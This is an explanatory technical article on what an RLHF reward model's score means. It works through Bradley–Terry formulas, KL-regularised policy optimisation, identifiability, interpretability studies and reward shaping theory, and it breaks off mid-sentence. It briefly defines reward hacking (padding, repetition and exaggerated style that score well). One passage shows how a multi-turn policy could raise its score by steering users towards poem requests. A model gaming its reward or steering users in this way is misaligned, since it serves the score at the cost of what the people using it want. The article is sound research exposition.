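# What a learned reward model's score means, and how that meaning depends on the policy trained on it

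## Reward models, policies and the question of what a score means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses suit people better. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and therefore to every response it could produce for a prompt. The language model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers fit the reward model to records of which responses people preferred, and then train the policy to produce responses with higher scores.

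Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the approach to revealed preference theory in economics, the idea that one can infer what people want from what they choose. The approach is attractive in practice because people often find it easier to recognise a good response than to write one. By the time a score shapes a policy, though, it reflects any actual person's opinion only indirectly, and researchers disagree about whether it has a meaning of its own or only one relative to the policy that developers train on it.

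### From human choices to a trained policy

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text by training on a very large collection of documents. They fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning, after which it follows instructions reasonably well. They rarely stop there, because good demonstrations are expensive and, for qualities such as tone or politeness, there is seldom one correct response to imitate (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

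So the next step is to ask people for comparisons. In the standard version, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The comparison records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

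The reward model is usually a language model too, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher than the rejected one. The policy is then trained by having it write responses to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The purpose of the reward model is to let this happen without a person reading the responses. Casper and colleagues add that in practice teams repeat the whole cycle or run its steps at the same time.

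By 2026, the learned scalar reward model is one of several sources of reward in use. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can check short mathematical answers or run code against tests, while open-ended writing and dialogue still call for learned reward models or for language models that judge against written criteria. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a language model trained with all of these in one stage. According to the paper, rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned reward models give steady signals and take little compute, but are easier to exploit. Generative reward models, which are language models that produce their evaluation as text, resist exploitation better but give noisier scores.

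Some developers have dropped the scalar reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning only on prompts whose answers a program can check, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a generative judge, guided by written criteria, for tasks that a program cannot check. Some newer designs still use the older mathematics. The generative reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each response with a fixed reference response, and its developers train it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one for scalar reward models.

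### The formulas

That loss rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

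where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2 and the Zuma answer 0, the model predicts that people will choose the Ramaphosa answer about 88 per cent of the time. Scores of 102 and 100 would give the same prediction, since only the difference enters.

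To fit the reward model, developers look for the scoring function under which the recorded choices are most probable. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled comparisons, $y_w$ is the response the person preferred, $y_l$ is the one the person rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. If the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the comparison adds about 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore add much more to the loss, and they have the largest effect on training.

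Policy training has an objective of its own. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The usual goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

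with both terms averaged over the training prompts. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference: the average, over the policy's responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Not everyone pays the price: GLM-5's developers removed the penalty from their training on mathematics, science and code to speed up improvement.

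With the penalty in place, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its score over $\beta$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so only $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

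Suppose a reference policy gives only two answers to the question about South Africa: Zuma 90 per cent of the time and Ramaphosa 10 per cent, with scores of 0 and 2 respectively, as before. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy answers Ramaphosa 45 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy, it does so 86 per cent of the time. A response to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its score. Real training only approximates this optimum, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. Developers instead sample responses and improve the policy in small steps.

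### Terms for what can go wrong

A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Increasing $n$ selects more strongly for high scores without changing the reward model.

Both uses raise the worry that the score is only a stand-in for the quality people want. Testing this with human judges at every stage would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the humans. They had it label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. A smaller model's score, which drives training or selection, is the proxy reward. The large model's score is the gold reward, which stands for true quality within the experiment but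 may itself differ from what people value.

Overoptimisation is training or selection past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues measured this effect. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended aim or that damage it. Liu and colleagues list familiar forms such as repetition, padding and exaggerated style, which score well but which human readers dislike.

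On-policy responses come from the policy being trained, and off-policy responses come from any other source. For a developer training a new model, both answers in the PRISM example are off-policy because Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4 generated them. On-policy comparisons also become off-policy once training has changed the policy enough. Distribution shift is the resulting difference between the responses a reward model learned from and those it has to score.

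### What can vary while the score stays the same

Once its training ends, a scalar reward model is a fixed function of text. Its input is a prompt and a response, with no field for the writer. The Ramaphosa answer gets the same number whether GPT-4 wrote it, a much smaller model wrote it or a person typed it in. In this literal sense no score depends on a policy. (The newer designs complicate this a little. In DeepSeek-V4 the policy itself serves as the judge and training improves both roles together, so the judge changes along the way. A generative judge can also return different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. The question is clearest for a single frozen scalar model.)

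Three other things may still vary, and people mean all of them when they talk about the meaning of a score.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 between the scores of two responses predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 88 per cent of the time. This prediction is about a prompt, two responses and a population of judges, and involves no policy. It is less clear whether a single score, without a comparison, carries any information about preference, given how much the loss leaves undetermined. It is also unclear whose preference the score represents. The standard model assumes that all annotators choose by the same underlying mechanism, but Liu and colleagues point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

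The reliability of a reward model's score depends on which policy wrote the response. A reward model might pick the better response in nine pairs out of ten when a terse policy wrote both, but in six out of ten when a long-winded policy did. A high score from the same reward model would then be good evidence of quality for the terse policy's responses and weak evidence for the long-winded policy's. Liu and colleagues stress that accurate predictions on the labelled comparisons do not guarantee accurate predictions on what the trained policy writes. Policy training makes the problem worse than an ordinary change of data would, because it raises the probability of whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates.

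(c) The same scores can lead different policies to different results after training, because the reference probabilities appear in the formula for the optimum. At $\beta = 1$, the reference policy that began with the Ramaphosa answer at 10 per cent ended at 45 per cent, and one that began at 50 per cent would end at 88 per cent. The speed of training can also differ. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly. They also show that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

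A reward model that ranks a policy's responses perfectly does as well as possible on (b), but the policy may still learn almost nothing from it. The claim that "the score depends on the policy" could therefore be true in one sense and false in another, and evidence for it in one sense may not bear on the others.

Researchers have given, or their methods imply, four answers to the question of what a score means:

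1. The score is an estimate of how much people value a response, a quantity that Liu and colleagues call latent utility and that exists whether or not anyone trains a policy on it.

2. The score is a means of putting policies in order, so two reward models mean the same thing when they order all policies alike, however much their individual numbers differ.

3. The score is a comparison between two policies, which Rafailov and colleagues write as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so that it has a policy in its very definition.

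4. The score is an estimate that draws its support from the responses people labelled, and its worth for a given policy depends on how well those responses cover what the policy writes.

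## The score as a measurement of human preference

Reading a reward model's score as a measurement assumes that people's preferences don't depend on any policy trained on them. The person in PRISM who preferred GPT-4's answer to Flan-T5-XXL's would have preferred it even if nobody had trained a policy on that choice. People value some responses more than others, their choices are evidence of how much, and the reward model turns that evidence into an estimate. If a policy later learns to write strange text that gets absurdly high scores, then on this view the estimate is wrong for that text, as a kitchen thermometer would be wrong inside a furnace, but the quantity being estimated has not changed.

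*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which the score can be read as a measurement of human preference. Every response has a fixed utility, a number for how good it is. Each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias, which can differ from response to response, and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from these assumptions, and its derivation doesn't involve a policy.

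### What a gap between scores means

The Ramaphosa answer's 2-point lead meant that judges were predicted to choose it 88 per cent of the time. A 1-point lead corresponds to about 73 per cent and a 3-point lead to about 95 per cent. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Anyone can check such a prediction by showing the two texts to new judges from the same population and counting how many choose each one.

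Gaps between scores also add up. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 3, and the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 95 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. A ranking alone could only predict that A beats C. This is probably the best argument that the scores carry information beyond the order.

The unit is less fixed than these percentages make it look, because it depends on the assumed noise. Sun and colleagues also derive a version in which the bias difference follows a standard normal curve, so that a gap of 1 means the higher-scored response is preferred 84 per cent of the time. They point out that the size of the noise is absorbed into the fitted utilities. If hurried annotators were twice as noisy about the same responses, every fitted gap would halve, so a 2-point gap would become 1 point. A point of score therefore measures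 value relative to how erratically a particular group of people judges it.

### What the comparisons leave open

When both responses in each comparison answer the same prompt, adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone to every score leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. The scores therefore have no natural zero. If a reward model gives 4 to an answer about South Africa and 1 to a poem about autumn, the labels are not evidence that the answer is better of its kind than the poem.

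The overall level of a reward model's scores can be arbitrary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response to a single question (a token is a word or part of one). Over the tokens that all ten models share, two versions of the same developer's 27-billion-parameter model gave average scores of −30.4 and −9.3. A score of −15 would therefore be far above average for the first model and far below average for the second.

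Statisticians remove the ambiguity by convention, usually by setting one item's score to zero or making all the scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend the second because it gives the smallest total variance in the estimates. Neither choice adds any information about people.

Comparisons must also link the items. Wu and colleagues restate a condition that Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. If no comparisons are made between the groups, raising or lowering all the scores in one group by the same amount fits the data equally well. If comparisons are made but one group always wins, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the groups' scores grows, so no finite gap is best.

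Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two language models' answers, has many comparisons linking the models it ranks. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a reward model's training data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each response would need on the order of $N \log N$. Each pair typically has one vote and no comparisons linking it to other pairs. The single vote for the Ramaphosa answer is compatible with a true preference rate of 60 per cent or 99 per cent, and the score gap that best fits that vote alone is infinite.

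A figure such as 88 per cent draws on thousands of other comparisons, because the network computes every score from features that many responses share. The pair's own label could not supply it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models this way, as Bradley–Terry models in which one learned function replaces the separate scores. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network, working from fixed numerical summaries of prompts and responses, approaches the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate, and recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. Their proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with those summaries and that training comes close to the best possible fit. The network's inference is legitimate where similar texts have similar value.

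Same-prompt comparisons can't determine how the score's level varies across prompts, because $c(x)$ cancels exactly in each comparison. This is true however many comparisons there are and however smooth the function is. A trained network still gives each prompt a definite level, but that level comes from its architecture, initial weights and training details, not from human choices. Sun and colleagues favour having annotators compare responses to different prompts, which would tie the levels together. Annotators would then have to answer odder questions, such as whether a poem is better as a poem than a proof is as a proof.

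Another remedy is to collect a different kind of label. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry scores give developers no trustworthy cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable responses. It proposes adding labels of good, normal or bad to some of the preference data, and training a model to give a probability to each of several ratings. This anchors the scale to whatever the labelling instructions define as good. Average accuracy in picking the better response rose by only 0.3 to 1.0 points across three benchmarks, depending on model size, but that accuracy is a poor test of whether a scale has the right zero.

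### Reading a reward model without a policy

Christian and colleagues learned a great deal from examining ten reward models on their own, which suggests that scores have meaning even without a policy in training. Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters. They scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3.

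Words with positive associations scored higher, and negative words scored higher when the researchers asked for the worst thing instead. But of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma scored various spellings of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues then compared the reward models' rankings with 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and say which they rank higher. The models' rankings of the same items had an average Kendall correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking, which, ignoring ties, means agreement on about 64 or 65 pairs in a hundred. The models agreed more with one another, with an average correlation of 0.55, or agreement on about 77 pairs in a hundred. A close match with the human ranking shouldn't be expected,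 because the visitors are not a representative sample and they saw pictures. But some discrepancies are hard to attribute to the website. "Black people" ranked about 200th of more than 7,000 items in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models'. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness led the models to give lower scores to any mention of certain groups.

Part of what a reward model contains comes from the labels. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a research post, describes an attempt to find this part in a reward model of about 7 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks another network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02, enough under Bradley–Terry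 to more than triple its odds of being preferred to any given rival. Other features lowered the scores of responses containing web addresses. A reader of the post counted the training comparisons and found 940 in which a web address appeared only in the rejected response, against 199 in which it appeared only in the preferred one. The model had learned a real pattern in its labels, but only crudely, since in the post's tests it scored made-up web addresses below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

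Another part of the score comes from the language model that developers start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extended the "love" and "freedom" finding to 54 prompts and to standard psychological word lists. Reward models built on Llama ranked words of agency, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and words of communion, such as "friends", lower. These differences were of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The word probabilities of the underlying language models showed the same contrast before any reward training.

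To rule out differences in data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed early, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, the gap shrank with more data, and overcoming most of it seemed to require roughly 100,000 comparisons. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

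These experiments partly support the measurement view. The score's content exists before any policy trains on it, and it can be read off and traced to causes. But two reward models trained on the same human choices gave different scores, and the difference came from text unrelated to those choices. This is expected from the identification problem, since something else must determine the score where the comparisons do not. An estimate that starts out biased and moves towards the evidence is still an estimate, and the narrowing gap fits that description. However, the Qwen result suggests that ordinary amounts of data may not move it far enough.

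### Preferences that no single number fits

More data would not help if no set of Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce the preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C, by a margin at least as large as either of the others. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard counterexample. They also note that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ preference probabilities between them, while the scores supply only $n-1$ free numbers. For ten responses, nine numbers have to reproduce forty-five probabilities.

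Reasonable judging can produce cycles. Suppose a judge compares responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and chooses whichever wins on two of the three. Response A ranks first, second and third on those qualities, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second. The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single score can represent only judges who trade the qualities off at consistent rates. It does not record those rates, and a low score does not show which kind of failure produced it. In the 2025 study, one model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while another's were mostly scraps of computer code. Christian and colleagues read the first set as traces of training for harmlessness and the second as traces of training for helpfulness.

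*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores can reproduce a set of preference probabilities exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Xing tested this condition on 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes, covering 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. The part of the preference pattern that no set of scores could represent made up 4.2 per cent of its total strength. Sampling noise alone would give about 2.5 per cent, and would produce a share as large as 4.2 per cent less than one time in a hundred.

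The scalar is therefore statistically false, though close in practice. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, some of that due to noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence for cycles weakened ($p = 0.06$). The votes also rank whole language models over many prompts and voters, and averaging can hide cycles as well as create them, so the votes don't show how often people's preferences among responses to one prompt form cycles.

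### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing's larger objection would stand even if there were no cycles. Two responses may split the judges evenly because they are about equally good. They may also split them evenly because one contains a serious mistake that takes ten minutes to find, and nobody spent ten minutes. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small gap. To separate them, Xing writes the log odds of a choice between $i$ and $j$ as

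$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R^*_i - R^*_j).$$

Here $R^*$ is the value a judge would assign after considering everything relevant. The nonnegative multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ represents how much attention the judge gives the comparison (it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty). The term $\eta_{ij}$ is a default preference, such as for whichever answer comes first or has the neater format. Ordinary reward modelling assumes that $\beta_{ij}$ is the same for every pair and that $\eta_{ij}$ is zero.

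Comparisons cannot separate values, attention and defaults. For any values $v$ of the responses and any levels of attention $\beta_{ij}$, setting each default to $\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$ fits the observed choices perfectly. A larger network or more labels of the same kind would not help, because all of these explanations predict the same labels. If we rule out defaults, the data constrain the direction of each preference, but attention can still stretch or shrink the gap between any two values.

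The ranking can also be wrong. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B and B better than C, and the majority is right about every pair. Sixty per cent choose A over B, 60 per cent choose A over C, and 88 per cent choose B over C, because C's faults are easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit orders items by their average share of wins. B's average is 64 per cent and A's is 60 per cent, so the fit ranks B first.

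A defender of measurement can fairly answer part of this argument. The proof lets attention and defaults vary without limit from pair to pair, and hardly any measurement in psychology would be valid under that assumption. The important question is how much they vary in practice, and nobody has measured this well for preference labelling. Xing's best evidence comes from a perceptual task in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same physical difference varied by a factor of six. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, but it would be surprising if people were more uniform about essays.

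The defender can also make a weaker claim, that the score estimates how people choose under the conditions in which they labelled, with the time and care they had. A gap of 2 would still mean an 88 per cent chance that they choose the higher-scoring response, but their inattention would be part of what the score measures. The estimate would still depend on who the judges were and which pairs they saw. This claim is much easier to defend but less useful, because preferences were measured to find out which responses are better, and hiding an error well does not make a response better.

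### Measuring strength directly

A more ambitious approach is to record more than the choice, such as how long it took. In the task with the bars, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but almost none (0.0001 bits) about how much closer it was. The decision time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

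*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses such signals to train a reward model. It groups comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all those made by one annotator. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from strongest preference to weakest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to those ranked higher. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Knowing the strength of preferences can also reveal ones that nobody expressed. For example, someone who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B presumably prefers B to C.

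In simulations where the true utilities were known, the method matched ordinary training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Results were weaker on real text. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Ranking comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed added 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference clear or slight added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Ranking by response time worked poorly, perhaps because the annotators also had to answer other questions while being timed.

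This pattern is awkward given Xing's proof. Agreement among annotators estimates the same choice probability more precisely, but that probability already mixes value, attention and defaults. Agreement therefore cannot distinguish options that are close in value from options whose difference in value is hidden. Response time is not derived from the choice, so it might distinguish them, but it is the signal that failed on real preference data. Kaufmann and colleagues also propose measuring whether a reward model has learned the right distances by correlating the sizes of its score gaps with the sizes of the true utility gaps. This correlation can be computed exactly only in simulation, because real datasets don't contain true utilities.

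Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only needs to rank them correctly, so the distances between scores don't matter, and that an ordinary classifier trained to predict which response wins can do this. The argument holds for best-of-$n$ sampling but not for training with a KL penalty, where a score gap of 4 moves the optimal policy much further than a gap of 2.

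## The score as an ordering of policies

In a more general account from reinforcement learning theory, a reward function has to rank policies correctly by the average reward they earn. On this view, two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies in the same order.

An ordering of policies carries more information than an ordering of responses. Suppose that, for the question about the South African president, the correct name scores 2, an admission of not knowing scores 1 and a wrong name scores 0. A policy that always admits not knowing averages 1. A policy that always guesses and is right 40 per cent of the time averages 0.8, so it ranks lower. If the correct name scored 10 instead, the three responses would keep their order, but the guessing policy would average 4 and rank higher. The ordering of policies therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between response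 scores.

Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably judges choose the better one, but when scores are averaged, it measures how much risk of a bad response is worth taking for the chance of a good one. Suppose judges reject a misspelled name 99 per cent of the time, a gap of about 4.6, but reject a dangerous medicine dose only 73 per cent of the time, a gap of 1, because few of them check the dose. A policy trained on those scores would lose less by giving four dangerous doses than by misspelling one name. Anyone who averages Bradley–Terry scores assumes that people choose most consistently where the most is at stake.

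### Bonuses that leave the order alone

The theory began with the problem that bonus rewards, which researchers often add to help a policy learn faster, can also change what it learns. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which bonuses avoid this. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the problem with an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle. The agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. In a simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every step and earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. It therefore gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this forever.

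To state the remedy, write $s$ for the current state, $a$ for the action the policy takes, $s'$ for the state that follows and $R(s,a,s')$ for the reward. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its size, where the discount $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a policy's value $J(\pi)$ is its average total reward. Potential shaping assigns every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds the bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each step. Over $T$ steps the bonuses add up to

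$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. The first term on the right shrinks to zero as $T$ grows if $\gamma$ is below 1, and if the task ends, we can remove it by setting the final state's potential to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, and the policy doesn't choose that state. The values of all policies therefore change by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. For the bicycle, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, going forward earns a bonus of 3 and going back loses 3, so circling earns no net bonus.

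Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

A single-turn language model fits this framework if the prompt is the starting state and the whole response is one action, after which the task ends. Shaping then adds $-\Phi(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$. This is the constant per prompt that human comparisons leave undetermined, and it is harmless in the single-turn case. It can do harm in a conversation of several turns, because the policy's replies influence which prompts come next, and a bonus for reaching certain prompts is not, in general, a difference of potentials. For example, if a reward model scores poems 3 points higher than factual answers, and developers train on the total over all turns, the policy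 can raise its total score by steering users towards asking for poems.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, restate the full condition for two reward functions to order all policies alike. They must differ only by shaping, by a positive factor, and by changes that leave the expected reward of every action in every state as it was. The last kind matters where chance decides the next state. For single-turn responses the condition comes down to

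$$r_2(x,y) = k\,r_1(x,y) + c(x), \qquad k>0.$$

The factor $k$ has to be the same for all prompts, because a policy can do better on one prompt and worse on another, and the change in its average score depends on the relative sizes of the gain and the loss.

### What the data settle and what each use needs

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) compare how much ambiguity about the reward function a data source leaves with how much a given use of the reward can tolerate. They represent the data source and the use as functions of the reward, $f$ and $g$. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the data source produces $f(R^*)$, so even with unlimited data a learner may settle on any $R'$ for which $f(R')=f(R^*)$. The data are good enough for the use if $g(R')=g(R^*)$ whenever $f(R')=f(R^*)$.

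Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones. If judges always chose the better response, their choices would reveal only the order of the responses. When judges make more mistakes on close pairs, the frequency of mistakes also reveals how much better one response is than the other. This works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and there are enough votes to measure each frequency. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data seldom meet such assumptions.

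The following table applies their test to single-turn language models. The second column concerns the data, and the last three concern uses. The increasing function $h$ is the same for all prompts.

| Change to the scores | Visible in same-prompt comparisons? | Best-of-$n$ | KL-regularised optimum at fixed $\beta$ | Comparing scores across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant per prompt, $r+c(x)$ | No | Same response | Same policy | Order can change |
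| Positive rescaling, $kr$ | Yes, if the noise level is fixed | Same response | Policy for $\beta/k$ | Same order, all gaps $k$ times as large |
| Any increasing function, $h(r)$ | Yes, unless $h$ only adds a constant | Same response | Usually a policy that no $\beta$ would give | Same order, relative gaps can change |

If the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold, same-prompt comparisons determine the reward up to a constant that can differ between prompts. Adding such a constant doesn't change which response best-of-$n$ selects or which policy is optimal under regularisation. It can change which responses pass a fixed cut-off applied to every prompt, so same-prompt comparisons are not enough to set that cut-off.

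The entry for rescaling follows from one line of algebra:

$$\mathbb{E}[k\,r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = k\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big).$$

The factor $k$ outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the scores by $k$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. In the earlier two-answer example, doubling the Ramaphosa answer's lead from 2 to 4 at $\beta=1$ raises its share under the optimal policy from 45 to 86 per cent, just as halving $\beta$ did. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without knowing the scale of the scores. Noisier annotators shrink that scale, which keeps the policy closer to the reference at the same $\beta$.

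Changing $\beta$ can't usually undo the effect of applying an arbitrary increasing function to the scores. For example, changing the scores 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 10 makes the upper gap nine times the lower one, whereas changing $\beta$ scales both gaps by the same factor.

Rescaling is awkward for the view that a score means an ordering of policies. The functions $r$ and $2r$ put all policies in the same order, yet they lead to different trained policies at the same $\beta$. Skalse and colleagues prove a closely related result for policies that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Such a policy determines the scale of the reward but not its shaping. A defender of the view can respond by ordering policies by the whole training objective, including the penalty. Then, if the reference policy gives every response some probability, two scores order all policies the same way only when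 they differ by a constant for each prompt. But this order depends on the reference policy and $\beta$ as well as on the score.

### How far apart two reward functions are

No learned reward model will match people's values exactly, so it would help to know how far off it is. Skalse and Abate explain why adding up the squared differences between two sets of scores fails to measure this. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand takes it far from the original by that measure without reordering any policies. A reward function whose values are all tiny is very close to its own negative, which reverses the order of every pair of policies.

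Researchers had usually judged a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that a bad result may be the fault of the training algorithm, and that a good one may come from a reward that would fail in a slightly different environment. Their alternative, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions directly. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

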